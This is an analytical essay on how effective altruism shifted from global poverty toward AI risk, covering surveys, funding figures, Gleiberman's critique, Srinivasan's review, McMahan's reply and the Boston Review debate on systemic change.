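This is a good example of someone taking a failed prediction seriously. Karnofsky lost a reason for doubt when he learned that the experts had no decisive reply to Bostrom, but this didn't show that Bostrom was right. He concluded that no academic field had the expertise to settle the matter. Some of the rest of his account should make a sceptic uneasy. He wrote that as he came to think better of effective altruists, he became more inclined to believe that they had reasoned carefully about AI. If they had convinced one another, his agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. He had also changed his mind about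 how much metrics and feedback matter in choosing a project, and had warmed to risky, long-term work. Kaufman's objection at the conference rested on the lack of feedback, so it would have had less force for Karnofsky in 2015 than in GiveWell's early years.

Karnofsky believed in the danger from AI by early 2015, but he wasn't sure work on it needed his money. Musk's gift and the new attention might have filled the funding gap just as he noticed it. That year the Open Philanthropy Project decided to help fund the Future of Life Institute's grants, and hired Daniel Dewey, who had moderated the panel at Google, to survey the field. In 2016 Karnofsky argued that reducing AI risk was an outstanding opportunity for philanthropists.

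He also explained that the project deliberately gave "major weight" to a few people, himself included, in choosing causes and grants, so a survey of the movement's members could not have predicted what the project would do. Matthews was right about the direction, since in the months when 37 per cent of members put poverty first and hardly any put AI first, one of GiveWell's founders was preparing to spend much more on AI.

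### Members since 2015

Many people made the same change. In *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42 per cent of respondents had changed their preferred cause since joining. Of those, 57 per cent had left global poverty and 54 per cent had moved to the long-term future, each a little under a quarter of all respondents. Peter Singer had by then warned that making existential risk the public face of effective altruism would reduce its chances of becoming a broad movement.

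The latest figures are in Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. Poverty clearly led in 2015, and AI has risen steadily since. The two now tie for first place on average ratings, with 35 per cent of respondents calling AI a top priority and 30 per cent choosing global health and poverty. Respondents could give several causes the top rating, so the form of the question may explain some of AI's rise from under 9.4 per cent, though probably not most of it.

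The averages combine groups with different priorities. When Pedersen and Moss asked people how they would divide the movement's resources, those who felt less engaged with effective altruism would give 45.8 per cent to causes that help people in the near term and 29.7 per cent to long-term causes, including global catastrophes. Highly engaged members would give 29.6 per cent to near-term causes and 38.9 per cent to long-term ones. The gap was starker in the 2022 results in Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*. Among the highly engaged, 47 per cent gave their highest rating only to a long-term cause and 13 per cent only to a near-term one. Among the less engaged, 26 per cent gave it only to a long-term cause and 31 per cent only to a near-term one.

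The closer people are to the centre of the movement, the less they favour work on global poverty. One explanation is that people who learn more find the arguments for AI work convincing. Another, suggested by a commenter on the 2022 results, is that the survey mostly measures engagement by whether people work directly for the movement, so someone who earns to give, or has a global health career outside it, looks less engaged while being just as committed. The same commenter said that advocates of global health had historically not been invited to the forum where the movement's leaders meet. If that's right, the 2015 complaint about marginalisation had some basis, and the low support for poverty work among leaders is partly a result of whom they invited.

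Support for AI work has risen while agreement with longtermism has fallen slightly since 2022. A reader of the 2024 results asked why anyone would class AI risk as a longtermist cause when so many people expect trouble within ten years. The survey team replied that people who rate AI highly still give almost twice as much to long-term causes as other respondents do. Most of them seem to care about the far future, even though they may not need it to justify their concern about AI.

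### Money since 2015

The Open Philanthropy Project became a separate organisation in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The 2025 figure is nearly 80 times the combined budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in 2015. With security and training for new researchers included, the 2024 total was already $168 million, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

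Giving to the poor did not collapse as attention to AI grew. GiveWell directed $397 million in 2024. Its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) put grants at $418 million for 2025 and more than $400 million for the first half of 2026, with a total near $1 billion likely for the year.

Much of that money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. In July 2026 they and Coefficient Giving raised their commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly as much as they had committed over the previous decade. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes this as a one-off surge. The funders are doing this mainly because they expect much more money for global health in the coming years, from themselves and others, and want charities to be ready for it. They warn that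 this future money depends on very volatile assets and may never arrive.

The prospect of powerful AI was the second reason the movement's largest funder decided to give more to the poor in 2026. If AI transforms the economy and people manage it safely, the world could become so much richer that the poor need less help from donors later, so the same money does more good now. Matthews had feared that belief in powerful AI would instead draw money away from the poor. The increase is a one-off, however, and could end with the year.

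Lucas Moore of Giving What We Can made a rough estimate of each cause's share of the money, with help from the AI model Claude, in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. He put global health at about 50 per cent, reducing global catastrophic risks at about 30 per cent (up from about 20 per cent in 2024) and animal welfare at about 10 per cent. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell account for roughly four fifths of the total, so the figures mostly reflect their decisions.

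Claims that AI has drawn money away from global poverty need care, because the data are poor. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) at first reported that funding for global health was shrinking to support AI and other long-term priorities. Readers soon found large gaps in the data. The estimate for GiveWell's grants in 2025 was about $155 million below GiveWell's own forecast, which turned out to be too low, and Open Philanthropy's database may have lacked as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. The revised version added the missing sums and withdrew some of the conclusions, including the one that total funding was falling.

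### Was AI the real aim from the start?

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student in development policy at the University of Antwerp, rejects the account assumed so far in this report, that the movement started with poverty and moved towards AI. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Gleiberman (2023) argues that existential risk was central from the beginning and that poverty was the public face. In this account, leaders could address both newcomers and insiders with words like "impartiality", which newcomers took to mean caring about people in distant countries and insiders took to mean caring about people in the distant future.

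She spent four years reading what effective altruists wrote online, without joining in, and based the paper on 4,836 texts. Some of her best evidence concerns the founders. Toby Ord was already a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007, when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped design its first logo. Nick Beckstead, who helped found the Centre for Effective Altruism, spoke to the press about global poverty while he was writing a dissertation on the overwhelming importance of the far future.

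Other texts discuss the strategy openly. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, advised the careers group that became 80,000 Hours to "talk about lives saved with their public face" and let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the other parts of effective altruism mattered to him only because they might bring more people to "the actual plot". Scott Alexander, who defended AI work at length against Matthews, wrote in 2015 that its supporters agreed "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". The Centre later drew its recruitment as a funnel, with a broad audience at the top and a small, committed core at the bottom.

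Some recruits resented this. One had been happy with the focus on the far future but said, "with some exaggeration", that the movement's communications resembled those of a conspiracy or a church. Another took several years to be persuaded about existential risk but "never felt duped". By 2019 a guide for organisers recommended mentioning AI early, so that newcomers attracted by the work on poverty would not feel they had fallen for a bait and switch.

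Gleiberman shows that several founders cared about existential risk long before the public heard of it, and that some people chose their examples with recruitment in mind. Her evidence that poverty was mainly a front is weaker. The same pseudonymous leader guessed that 10 to 15 per cent of Giving What We Can's general membership was heavily interested in existential risk, so by that estimate at least 85 per cent were not. She also concentrated on posts by leaders and committed members and on discussions of how to present the movement. She did no interviews because she expected less candid answers. That is a sensible way to find out whether anyone had such a strategy, but it can't show how many people followed it.

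GiveWell's history does not fit her account well. She names it as one of the two organisations the movement grew from, but its co-founder, Karnofsky, knew the case for AI work from 2007 and resisted it for years. He published his long criticism of MIRI in 2012, the year she gives for the movement's formal launch. The idea that poverty was a front is also unconvincing for Moskovitz and Tuna, who had committed about $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations before they promised the second billion.

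A message can be ambiguous without anyone having planned it that way. "Do the most good you can" leads to bed nets if you think nobody can predictably affect the far future, and to AI safety if you think somebody can. People who disagree about that can sincerely use the same slogan. Gleiberman herself has "no doubt" that everyone involved believes they are doing good.

Her account is more persuasive about the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it changes how the Centre's reply to Matthews reads. In that reply, Hutchinson and her colleague said that the people focused on AI were in the minority, and the surveys support that. They thanked Nick Beckstead, among others, for helping with the draft.

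## What did the London Review of Books object to, and where does AI come in?

Amia Srinivasan's review of *Doing Good Better*, titled *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, is mostly about MacAskill's book and the moral philosophy behind it. Srinivasan thought the movement's calculations worked for a narrow range of problems, but she objected to using them as a general guide to what people should do, with AI as her example of what can go wrong. Only two of the review's twenty or so paragraphs are about existential risk, and only one of those is mainly about AI.

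She was not a hostile reader. Halfway through the book she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, and she talked at length with MacAskill before publishing, according to Benjamin Todd, who ran 80,000 Hours. Todd started the *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 21 September. He called the article some of the most thoughtful outside criticism he had seen in some time, admitted that his "gut response is defensive", and answered it extract by extract. *Left-wing critique of effective altruism* (2015), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, recommended the review with the caveat "Not my view". The philosopher Brian Leiter was more enthusiastic. In *More on "effective altruism"* (2015), on Leiter Reports, he took her last paragraph as a nice way of calling the movement "a pernicious reactionary distraction".

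### Health in a single unit

MacAskill compares health programmes using quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. Effective altruists did not invent the unit. *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, an article on healthcare rationing, describes it as the standard that emerged over forty years for setting priorities when there isn't enough money to treat everyone.

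Srinivasan explained the method fairly, with a worked example. On the scale she used, a year with Aids is worth 0.5 without antiretroviral drugs and 0.9 with them, and a year of blindness is worth 0.4.

- Antiretrovirals for a 40-year-old Aids patient improve five years she would have lived anyway, and add five more: (0.4 × 5) + (0.9 × 5) = 6.5 QALYs.
- A cure for a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70 improves fifty years: 0.6 × 50 = 30 QALYs.

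The cure does more than four times as much good, but whether a donor should pay for it depends on the price. If the cure cost £30,000 and the drugs cost £2,600 (both invented prices), a QALY would cost £1,000 through the cure and £400 through the drugs.

Srinivasan called QALYs "a universal currency for misery". MacAskill also uses them to compare careers. At 36.5 QALYs per life, the doctor in his example, who works in a poor country, adds 10,950, and the financier, who pays for bed nets, adds about 21,000.

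She doubted the exchange rates, which rest on patients' own ratings. People on dialysis rate their lives at 0.56, while people who don't need it guess 0.39. Dialysis may be less bad than outsiders think, or so awful that patients forget what life was like before. A cure that gives someone ten years free of dialysis is worth 4.4 QALYs by the patients' ratings and 6.1, over a third more, by other people's guesses.

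Her scale has a worse problem, which she didn't mention. Saving the life of a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70 is worth 20 QALYs, while saving a sighted one is worth 50. This is hard to fix within the method, because the more a cure for blindness is worth, the less the life of someone who stays blind must be worth.

Todd thought Srinivasan had misunderstood what QALYs were for. MacAskill used them to compare health outcomes, but by "good" he meant the welfare of all sentient beings. Two months later Todd (2015), in *We care about WALYs not QALYs*, gave the *London Review* as his example of press coverage that made effective altruists look "laughably narrow". He said they cared about wellbeing, and health was only one part of it. He partly blamed effective altruists themselves, who sometimes said they wanted to maximise QALYs, and he thought readers of MacAskill's book would remember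 the unit and forget the disclaimers. His criticism is a little hard on Srinivasan, who had written that MacAskill used health as a proxy and that nothing in principle stopped effective altruists from counting justice or dignity as well.

Measuring wellbeing is also much harder than saying that it is what counts. The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, held a workshop on the subject with funders and economists, and its *Workshop Summary* (2026) lists someone from Coefficient Giving among the twelve speakers. Its *Pivotal Questions Initiative* calls the current ways of converting QALYs into units of wellbeing "rough". Estimates of the neutral point, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, range from 2 to 5 on a scale of 0 to 10. Suppose a bed net gives a child 60 more years at a level of 4. If the neutral point is 2, the child gains 2 × 60 = 120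 points, but if it is 5, the child loses 60 points and the net has done harm.

### Where the numbers stop helping

Srinivasan's first objection was that calculation adds less as the figures become more uncertain, and people rely more on common sense. She asked whether anyone needs a sophisticated model to know that American prisons need fixing, or that one shouldn't deal in subprime mortgages. She argued that effective altruists have less that is distinctive to offer as they go deeper into politics.

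Todd agreed that this was a good point, but thought the contribution could still be substantial even if it was smaller than it first seemed. A commenter on his thread rejected the mortgage example, arguing that people with poor credit should be free to borrow from a willing lender, and that extending credit to them had once been a progressive cause. The commenter may be wrong, but people evidently don't all reach the same answer by common sense.

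MacAskill's estimate for the student who wanted to become an MP is a good test of the objection. With odds of one in thirty, the estimate came to £8 million. With odds of one in 3,000, it would have been £80,000. Common sense can suggest that politics might be worthwhile, but it is bad at telling those two cases apart. The odds came from historical records, but the value of a seat is a much less reliable figure. Reviewing the book in *Moral Renegades*, Simpson (2016) quoted MacAskill's defence that such guesses are better than "simply throwing up our hands and randomly choosing an activity". But Srinivasan's alternative was judgement, not a random choice, and someone with good political judgement might well do better than a calculation that relies on one bad number.

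She was more generous about what she called "the circumscribed realm of controlled intervention". Her review repeated MacAskill's claim that deworming improves the education of Kenyan schoolchildren more than extra textbooks or teachers do. A doctor with experience in international health wrote to the *London Review* that this was simply wrong, and Leiter Reports reprinted the letter in October. The doctor said that the claim rested almost entirely on a 2004 study by Miguel and Kremer, which Aiken, Davey and colleagues had recently "debunked", and that children needed a decent, well-resourced school system. Defenders of effective altruism disputed the word "debunked". Leiter called this quibbling, but someone deciding whether to fund deworming would want to know whether the new work had refuted the old result or only weakened it. A donor's next £100 also won't pay for a school system, so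 the need for good schools doesn't settle how to spend it.

The doctor was right that the evidence was in trouble. In July Singer had already had to answer the economist Angus Deaton, who said that a major review of the research contradicted GiveWell's recommendation of deworming. MacAskill later commented under a forum post with the blunt title *William MacAskill misrepresents much of the evidence* that he had become "less happy" with how his book presented deworming, and that his list of errata had reflected this for two years. (He also wrote to the *London Review* himself, and MacAskill, in *Media Coverage*, links to his letter beside the entry for Srinivasan's article.)

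So the numbers can be wrong even for a pill that researchers have tested in schools. But other researchers could re-examine the Kenyan study and argue about what it showed. Work on AI offered nothing comparable to check, as Kaufman had complained.

### Two paragraphs about AI

Her second objection, which worried her more, was that people could use the method to hear what they wanted to hear. Her example was AI. She wrote that MacAskill cared most about cost-effective philanthropy, global poverty and career choice, so she had to look outside his book for the example. She took it from the conference at Google, crediting Matthews for her account of the event. She gave Bostrom's calculation and named some rich donors from the technology industry, but did not discuss whether a superintelligent machine was likely or would be dangerous.

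She also got the remedy wrong. She wrote that the movement's "favoured solution is to invest more money in AI research", and that its logic led to spending more on computers. A commenter on *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* replied that people who worried about AI wanted more safety research and, if anything, opposed spending money to make AI more capable. The mistake is easy to make, and Matthews had written something similar, but her argument relies on it. It would be suspiciously convenient for Silicon Valley if the movement's calculations favoured buying more computers, but it is less obviously flattering to the industry if they favour worrying about what it is building.

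Her two objections are also in tension. If the numbers add nothing to common sense once they become uncertain, effective altruists should have ended up with commonsense views about the future, and in 2015 hardly anybody thought it was common sense that AI might kill everyone. The best way to reconcile the objections is to say that when the numbers are uncertain, people rely on what they already believe. Most people rely on common sense, and some rely on ideas they picked up from Bostrom.

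Some of the effective altruists who took up AI risk do not seem to have believed in it beforehand. Todd and his colleagues had started with poverty, and Karnofsky had published his doubts about MIRI before he gave them up, so AI was not a conclusion he had wanted to reach. But no expected value calculation seems to have persuaded him. He changed his mind mainly because the experts turned out to have no strong objections. Kaufman, who was just as fond of cost-effectiveness figures, looked at the same cause and stayed with poverty.

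The case of AI therefore supports Srinivasan's first objection better than her second. The figures were too uncertain to settle anything, so people relied on their judgement, and some effective altruists judged very differently from her. This difference doesn't show that they were fooling themselves, but because their conclusions depended so little on the arithmetic, it also doesn't show that the method led them to a hard truth.

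Simpson, writing ten months later, shared her unease and feared that "Silicon Valley types and their moral priorities" would take over the movement, but the priority he had in mind was curing old age rather than AI.

### The most good, or just some good?

In 1972 Peter Singer compared a person who buys luxuries instead of helping the very poor to a man who walks past a child drowning in a pond to keep his clothes clean. Srinivasan took this argument seriously. If distance makes no moral difference, then anyone with money to spare is in the same position as the man at the pond, and even a trip to the cinema may be wrong. An income above £34,000 put a person in the richest 1 per cent of the world.

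She thought effective altruists had borrowed Singer's argument and hidden its conclusion. They ask people to give 10 per cent, and MacAskill says a "cushy lifestyle" is fine if you give a lot. She argued that they mean either that people must do the most good possible, which would overturn nearly everyone's life, or only that people should try to make things better, which every decent person already believes. If they mean the second, she couldn't see what was new, or why one of the organisers at Google had called effective altruism perhaps the last social movement we would ever need.

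Todd replied that effective altruists try to do the most good they can *with a significant part of their resources*, which he put at over 10 per cent. That is a real third option, and it isn't a truism. Training one guide dog and its owner costs £32,400, or about $50,000 at the time. At MacAskill's price for bed nets, that money would save around 15 lives. Plenty of decent people give to guide dog charities in memory of a blind relative. MacAskill says that choosing a charity for that reason is wrong, and most of them would disagree with him.

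The difficulty returns when we ask why people should give a tenth of their income. Someone who earns $50,000 and gives $5,000 saves about one and a half people a year. Another $3,400 would save one more, and the reason for giving it is just as strong as the reason for giving the first $3,400. As Simpson wrote, there is "no natural, discernible threshold" at which a person has given enough. Singer, replying to his own critics in *Boston Review*, quoted a donor whose budget had "plenty of room" for what mattered most to her, including raising a daughter. Her example shows that people can give generously without being miserable, but it doesn't show that she is justified in giving no more than she does.

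One possible defence is that asking for less raises more. If a hundred people will give 10 per cent and only ten will give 50, and all have the same income, the smaller request brings in twice as much. Srinivasan thought MacAskill had probably chosen his cheerful tone for this reason, since a gloomier book would inspire less giving. But this defence only explains what the movement should ask of strangers, not what a committed member should do with her own next $3,400. Srinivasan wasn't alone in expecting the demanding version. A commenter on Todd's thread had always associated effective altruism with the radical reading and was somewhat surprised that others didn't.

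### The bereaved friend and the fistula hospital

Srinivasan's most serious objection was that impartial calculation gives the wrong answers about what people should do. She said that a utilitarian who could spend a few hours either consoling a bereaved friend or earning money for an effective charity must choose to earn the money.

Todd replied, "I doubt it", and did not explain. By the movement's own figures, he probably should have been more worried. Three hours of work at $50 an hour earns $150. At $3,400 per life saved and 36.5 QALYs per life, that buys 1.6 years of healthy life. An evening spent comforting a friend would have to do a remarkable amount of good to match that. He could argue that people who abandon their friends may not stay generous for long, but that is an odd reason to visit someone in mourning.

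His second answer was that effective altruists don't aim to devote themselves entirely to helping others, so they can stay with the friend even if a strict utilitarian can't. Srinivasan had anticipated this reply. She wrote that you should stay "because it's your friend that is in distress", not because you have already done your share of good elsewhere. Srinivasan wouldn't criticise an effective altruist who gives away a tenth of her income and then sits with her friend; her only disagreement with him is about why the effective altruist was free to stay.

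They also disagree about what to do when choosing a charity. MacAskill had visited a hospital in Addis Ababa that treats women with fistula, an injury usually caused by childbirth. He hugged some of the patients, and they thanked him for coming. He later decided not to donate to the foundation that supports the hospital, because he could help more people by giving elsewhere. He thought that favouring these women would mean acting for "emotional rather than moral reasons", and that it would be unfair to others he had not met, since it was arbitrary that he had visited that hospital and not another.

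Srinivasan answered that it is just as arbitrary which friends and family we have, yet we owe them something we don't owe strangers. Perhaps even a hug or a word of thanks can create a bond between people who met by chance. She added that it was hardly fair to the women that their condition was too expensive to be "worth" treating.

Srinivasan is convincing about friends but less so about the hospital. A friendship lasts for years and each person relies on it, whereas the patients in Addis Ababa had no reason to expect anything from a visiting philosopher. If a short visit gives patients a claim on the visitor, help will go to whichever sick people are easiest for rich foreigners to visit, and women in a hospital with no airport nearby will get less of it. MacAskill's word "unfair" seems about right for that result. It is also unfair that the fistula patients are ill, but the same is true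 of the children with malaria, and a donor with a fixed sum can't put both right.

She used the same idea to argue against harmful careers. In her view, you shouldn't profit from exploiting people even if the good effects outweigh the bad, because "it's your life", and what you do with it matters as well as what happens because of it. MacAskill had compared a banker who gives to charity with Oskar Schindler, who supplied the Nazis with munitions to save 1,200 Jews. The comparison with banking is tasteless, but it is awkward for her, because few people think Schindler should have refused to supply the munitions. Good effects must sometimes be enough to justify taking part in something terrible. In practice, their views had become quite close, as MacAskill no longer recommended jobs that he thought did direct harm.

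### McMahan's defence

Jeff McMahan, the White's Professor of Moral Philosophy at Oxford, wrote the fullest reply from a philosopher. His *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016) grouped Srinivasan with several other critics and called their work "derisive and contemptuous in tone yet weak in argument". He said most of them were repeating objections to utilitarianism that Bernard Williams had made in the 1970s. Williams held that a morality that gives your own projects and attachments no special weight cuts you off from what makes your life worth living.

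McMahan's first answer was that effective altruism doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Singer argued from one widely shared belief about a drowning child, and Peter Unger reached the same conclusion in *Living High and Letting Die* without relying on any general theory, so refuting utilitarianism wouldn't refute either argument.

That is right about the duty to give, but less clearly right about the duty to choose the most effective charity, because an example with one child in one pond involves no choice about whom to help. If we add a second pond with five children in it, most people would run to the five, and a non-utilitarian can use the same reasoning to support funding bed nets without much trouble. But if the one child is their own daughter, most people would run to her, and the example becomes Srinivasan's. She and MacAskill disagree about whether the women at the hospital were more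 like the daughter or more like a stranger.

He also argued that the appeal to one's own life would excuse too much. If having my own projects excuses me from saving a stranger, it should also excuse me from the duty not to kill her when killing her would serve those projects just as well. Nobody accepts that. Srinivasan could reply that killing is worse than failing to save, as most people believe, and her remarks on mortgages and exploitation suggest that she would. But then her argument would rely mostly on the difference between killing and failing to save, and much less than she implied on the thought that it's *my* life.

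Srinivasan had called effective altruism "profoundly individualistic", because its followers take everyone else's behaviour as given and ask only what one more person can add. McMahan thought they were right to do this. "I am neither a community nor a state", he wrote, so he could decide only his own actions. He argued that some people should work for political change while others help the poor directly, and that condemning the second group is like blaming a doctor who treats war victims for not removing the war's causes. Eighteen years earlier, Martha Nussbaum had made much the same complaint about Unger in the same magazine, and McMahan had helped Unger write his reply.

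Simpson was not quite satisfied, because in revolutions, the early labour movement and the great civil rights campaigns, people had asked each other to stop considering what each of them personally achieved. A good soldier, he wrote, cares whether the war is won, not how much of the credit is his. He admitted that this objection matters only if beating poverty depends on that sort of solidarity, and that individualism is common nearly everywhere, so effective altruists may simply have picked it up from the rest of society.

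McMahan's reply is weakest where he interprets Srinivasan. He accused her of treating common sense as beyond challenge and of ridiculing MacAskill's views, citing her phrase "satisfyingly counterintuitive" as an example of the ridicule. But the phrase reads more like a compliment, and Marginal Revolution quoted the whole paragraph it opens as a good short statement of what effective altruism recommends. McMahan's argument was stronger when he noted that people once thought abolitionists and campaigners for women's votes absurd, so a moral view's departure from everyday thinking can't count for much against it. Srinivasan had asked why the universal point of view should overrule our ordinary ethics, but she gave no argument that our ordinary ethics should overrule it. McMahan ended by calling his opponents' tone "suggestive of bad faith", though he had promised at the start not to speculate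 about their psychology.

He does not mention AI. He describes the main goal of most effective altruists as preventing suffering and early death from poverty and disease, and says that none of their philosophical critics rejects it. That was a fair description of most members at the time, but it leaves out the part of the movement that gave Srinivasan's article its title. The criticism he found "quite forceful" was about poverty and came from economists. They had evidence that foreign charities can undermine the work of governments in poor countries, and can help a dictator stay in power by making life there just bearable enough.

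## Would political reform do more good than the causes effective altruists chose?

In July 2015, about a month before the conference at Google, *Boston Review* published a forum on poverty. Eleven writers, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Angus Deaton, responded to an essay by Peter Singer. The responses by Acemoglu, Deaton, Jennifer Rubenstein and Iason Gabriel do not mention AI or human extinction. Singer's reply names all eleven respondents but mentions neither subject, so if any of the others raised them, he did not respond on those points.

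The forum's main objection was that effective altruists relieve the effects of poverty but do not address its political causes. Their critics wanted systemic change, meaning reform of the institutions that produce a problem. Pete Mills had already made this kind of complaint in 2012, when he accused 80,000 Hours of following an unstated rule, "don't rock the boat" (quoted in Berkey, 2017, *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*). By 2018, according to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), most of the debate in the philosophical literature on effective altruism was about institutions.

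### What the forum's critics said

According to HistPhil's *In The Boston Review*, Singer's essay begins with a former Princeton student who took a job on Wall Street so that he could give more to the poor. It also describes Miles Scott, a five-year-old with leukaemia whom the Make-A-Wish Foundation turned into "Batkid" for a day in San Francisco. Gunther (2015) reprints the passage in *What's not to like about Effective Altruism?*. An average wish costs $7,500, and Singer said the same money could save at least three children from malaria. At MacAskill's price, it would save two. Rubenstein, a political theorist, agreed that this kind of reasoning was far better than fundraising with polar bears and rock stars, but she and the others thought Singer should also have compared bed nets with politics.

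Acemoglu compared outsiders who provide healthcare to vigilantes who fight crime. People may welcome vigilantes at first, but vigilantes are biased and answer to nobody, and the citizens they protect start to wonder why they should pay for police. He feared that a state that leaves its clinics to others might similarly find it harder to win trust or become competent at anything else, and that its citizens would have less reason to monitor it. The objection is strongest against charities that run whole hospitals and weakest against GiveDirectly, whose recipients can spend their cash on any doctor they like.

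Acemoglu also doubted that anyone could say which charities use money best. Comparing them requires judging how much better it is to save a one-year-old's life than to send a six-year-old to school, and no trial can settle that. Economic growth has lifted more people out of poverty than anything else, but nobody can measure a charity's effect on growth. If growth depends on decent political institutions, a watchdog such as Amnesty International could do more good than a charity that hands out vaccines. It could also do much less, and a donor can't tell which from Acemoglu's argument.

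Earning to give also bothered Acemoglu. If regulators had let Microsoft build a stronger monopoly, Bill Gates might have had twice as much to give away, but Acemoglu doubted that this would have been a better life. An effective altruist can agree, since the calculation ought to include the harm the monopoly does to everyone else.

Deaton more bluntly called development a political problem. He pointed out that the World Bank and the American aid agency use the same evidence as GiveWell, with far more money, and have not ended poverty. That is a good reason to doubt that bed nets will end it, but GiveWell claimed only that a few thousand dollars can save a life. Deaton disputed that too. He wrote of the recent Ebola epidemic that "lack of money is not killing people", but then blamed health systems that were "chronically disorganized and underfunded", which implies that lack of money was part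 of the problem.

Deaton's example of Rwanda is harder to answer. He accused its president, Paul Kagame, of "farming" Rwandan children by letting more of them live in exchange for foreign support for an oppressive regime. Unlike the usual criticism that aid fails, this objection gets stronger the better the aid works, because a health programme that saves more children also earns the regime more support. A small donor can't reply that her gift is too small to prop anyone up, since the good it does is small too. The objection depends on how much harm comes with each life saved. Deaton gave no estimate of that, and one would presumably be needed before ending aid that keeps children alive. Singer noted that Deaton's own book had called the case for aid against diseases such as HIV and smallpox strong.

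As an alternative, Deaton told his students to go to Washington or London and fight the arms trade, tariffs that hurt African farmers, and trade deals that benefit only drug companies. Otherwise, they could move to Africa and become citizens.

Rubenstein objected partly that a movement of altruists leaves out the people with most at stake, because a poor woman who spends everything she has on getting her own community out of poverty doesn't count as an altruist in Singer's sense. Singer had compared a good donor to someone who kicks open the door of a burning building and saves a hundred people. Rubenstein thought this encouraged donors to see themselves as saviours and to overlook how rich countries contribute to poverty. Gunther, who interviewed her, framed this as a question about who started the fire. Rubenstein expected the cheap health programmes to run out eventually, leaving work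 that outsiders could do only by following activists in poor countries. To guide donors, she suggested a database of effective social movements, which is very much an effective-altruist idea, and she kept the principle that some donations do vastly more good than others.

In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2017), the political philosopher Gabriel used a thought experiment to argue that effective altruists neglect the worst off. One programme lifts literate men in cities out of poverty, and another works with illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who are harder to help. If the first adds more to total welfare, a donor who cares only about the total will always choose it, and the widows and disabled people will get nothing. Many people would call that unjust. But it is a strange argument for systemic change, because lower tariffs would probably also help literate men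 in cities before they helped rural widows.

Rob Reich of Stanford called effective altruists "unabashed technocrats" and suspected that, if they could design a society from scratch, they would not choose democracy. He sat on GiveWell's board, so he can't have thought the technocrats were all bad. The other respondents ranged more widely:

- Larissa MacFarquhar called effective altruism "the drone program of altruism" and feared that it would weaken people's emotional ties.
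- Paul Brest wondered whether effective altruists free-ride on the donors who pay for the arts.
- Leila Janah preferred fair trade and businesses that pay a living wage.
- Emma Saunders-Hastings asked how to weigh people's welfare against their right to choose for themselves.
- András Miklós argued, in *A Response to Peter Singer* (2015), that companies need guidance on doing good as much as individuals do.
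- Catherine Tumber thought the student on Wall Street was adding to the suffering of the world's poor.

### A principle that cannot lose

Singer replied briefly to most of this. He said the poor do have a choice, because nobody has to accept GiveDirectly's money or spend it in a particular way. But they still have no say in what the movement does, which was Rubenstein's point. Singer also argued that caring about consequences need not make anyone a technocrat, since Bentham and his utilitarian followers had led the campaign for democratic reform in Britain. People often don't know the root causes of poverty or can't remove them, he said, and then treating the symptoms is the best they can do. He called the results "not bad for Band-Aids," listing examples from preventing blindness to feeding the hungry.

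His main answer to every critic who favoured political reform was that effective altruists will work for reform if it has a higher expected value than bed nets. Nobody can refute them by finding a better strategy, he wrote, "because effective altruists will then adopt that strategy". Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Is There a Conflict Between Altruism and Economic Growth* (2015) had already pointed out this convenience, calling effective altruism "pretty much good by definition".

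Ben Kuhn, in *The Slippery Utilitarian*, objected that Singer was defending something nobody had attacked. He distinguished the claim that people should improve the world as effectively as they can from the group of people who roughly agree on how to do it. Acemoglu and Deaton were saying that the group was wrong because it had overlooked promising strategies, and saying that it would change course if it learned of its mistake didn't answer them. Kuhn thought the movement's defenders had to show that the critics' strategies weren't the best ones, or admit that the movement had chosen wrongly. The economist Eva Vivalt, in *In defense of effective altruism*, sided with Singer but thought a lot of the criticism of the movement's choices was valid. She thought the principle of effective altruism didn't imply those choices.

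Luke Muehlhauser replied under Kuhn's post that the Open Philanthropy Project already had programmes on criminal justice, macroeconomic policy and immigration, and that it wanted to look into structural approaches to global poverty but didn't have the staff yet. This answers the charge that effective altruists ignored politics altogether, but not the forum's charge, which was about global poverty. Open Philanthropy, the movement's biggest funder, had not yet compared reform with bed nets, though in the same year it found someone to survey the field of AI risk.

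80,000 Hours made the most enthusiastic reply. EA Forum's *Systemic change* dates Robert Wiblin's article "Effective altruists love systemic change" to 8 July 2015, a week after the forum. Wiblin called the criticism "bizarre on its face", because nothing about wanting to do the most good rules out politics. As evidence he listed people who were already campaigning for open borders, lobbying for farm animals or advising the British government on aid, and a start-up that was spending the summer sending submissions to American officials. He also named reforms he would welcome, including a price on carbon, a crackdown on money leaving poor countries illegally, and rules to stop banks from passing their risks on to governments.

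The list shows that some effective altruists cared about politics, as the 2014 survey had also found, but it is weaker evidence of how much they were doing. One of Wiblin's items was that he had discussed a guaranteed minimum income half a dozen times that year. He admitted that 80,000 Hours had not done enough research to recommend such reforms over the alternatives.

He also explained why the movement looked so unpolitical. It started with things like bed nets, where the evidence was best, to learn how to do the research. This is sensible, but Gabriel's 2017 paper describes the risk that people who begin with randomised trials get used to a standard of proof that a national campaign can never meet, because nobody can observe the same country both with and without the campaign. Gabriel noted that all but one of the top charities recommended by GiveWell and Giving What We Can treated tropical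 diseases, for which trials are plentiful.

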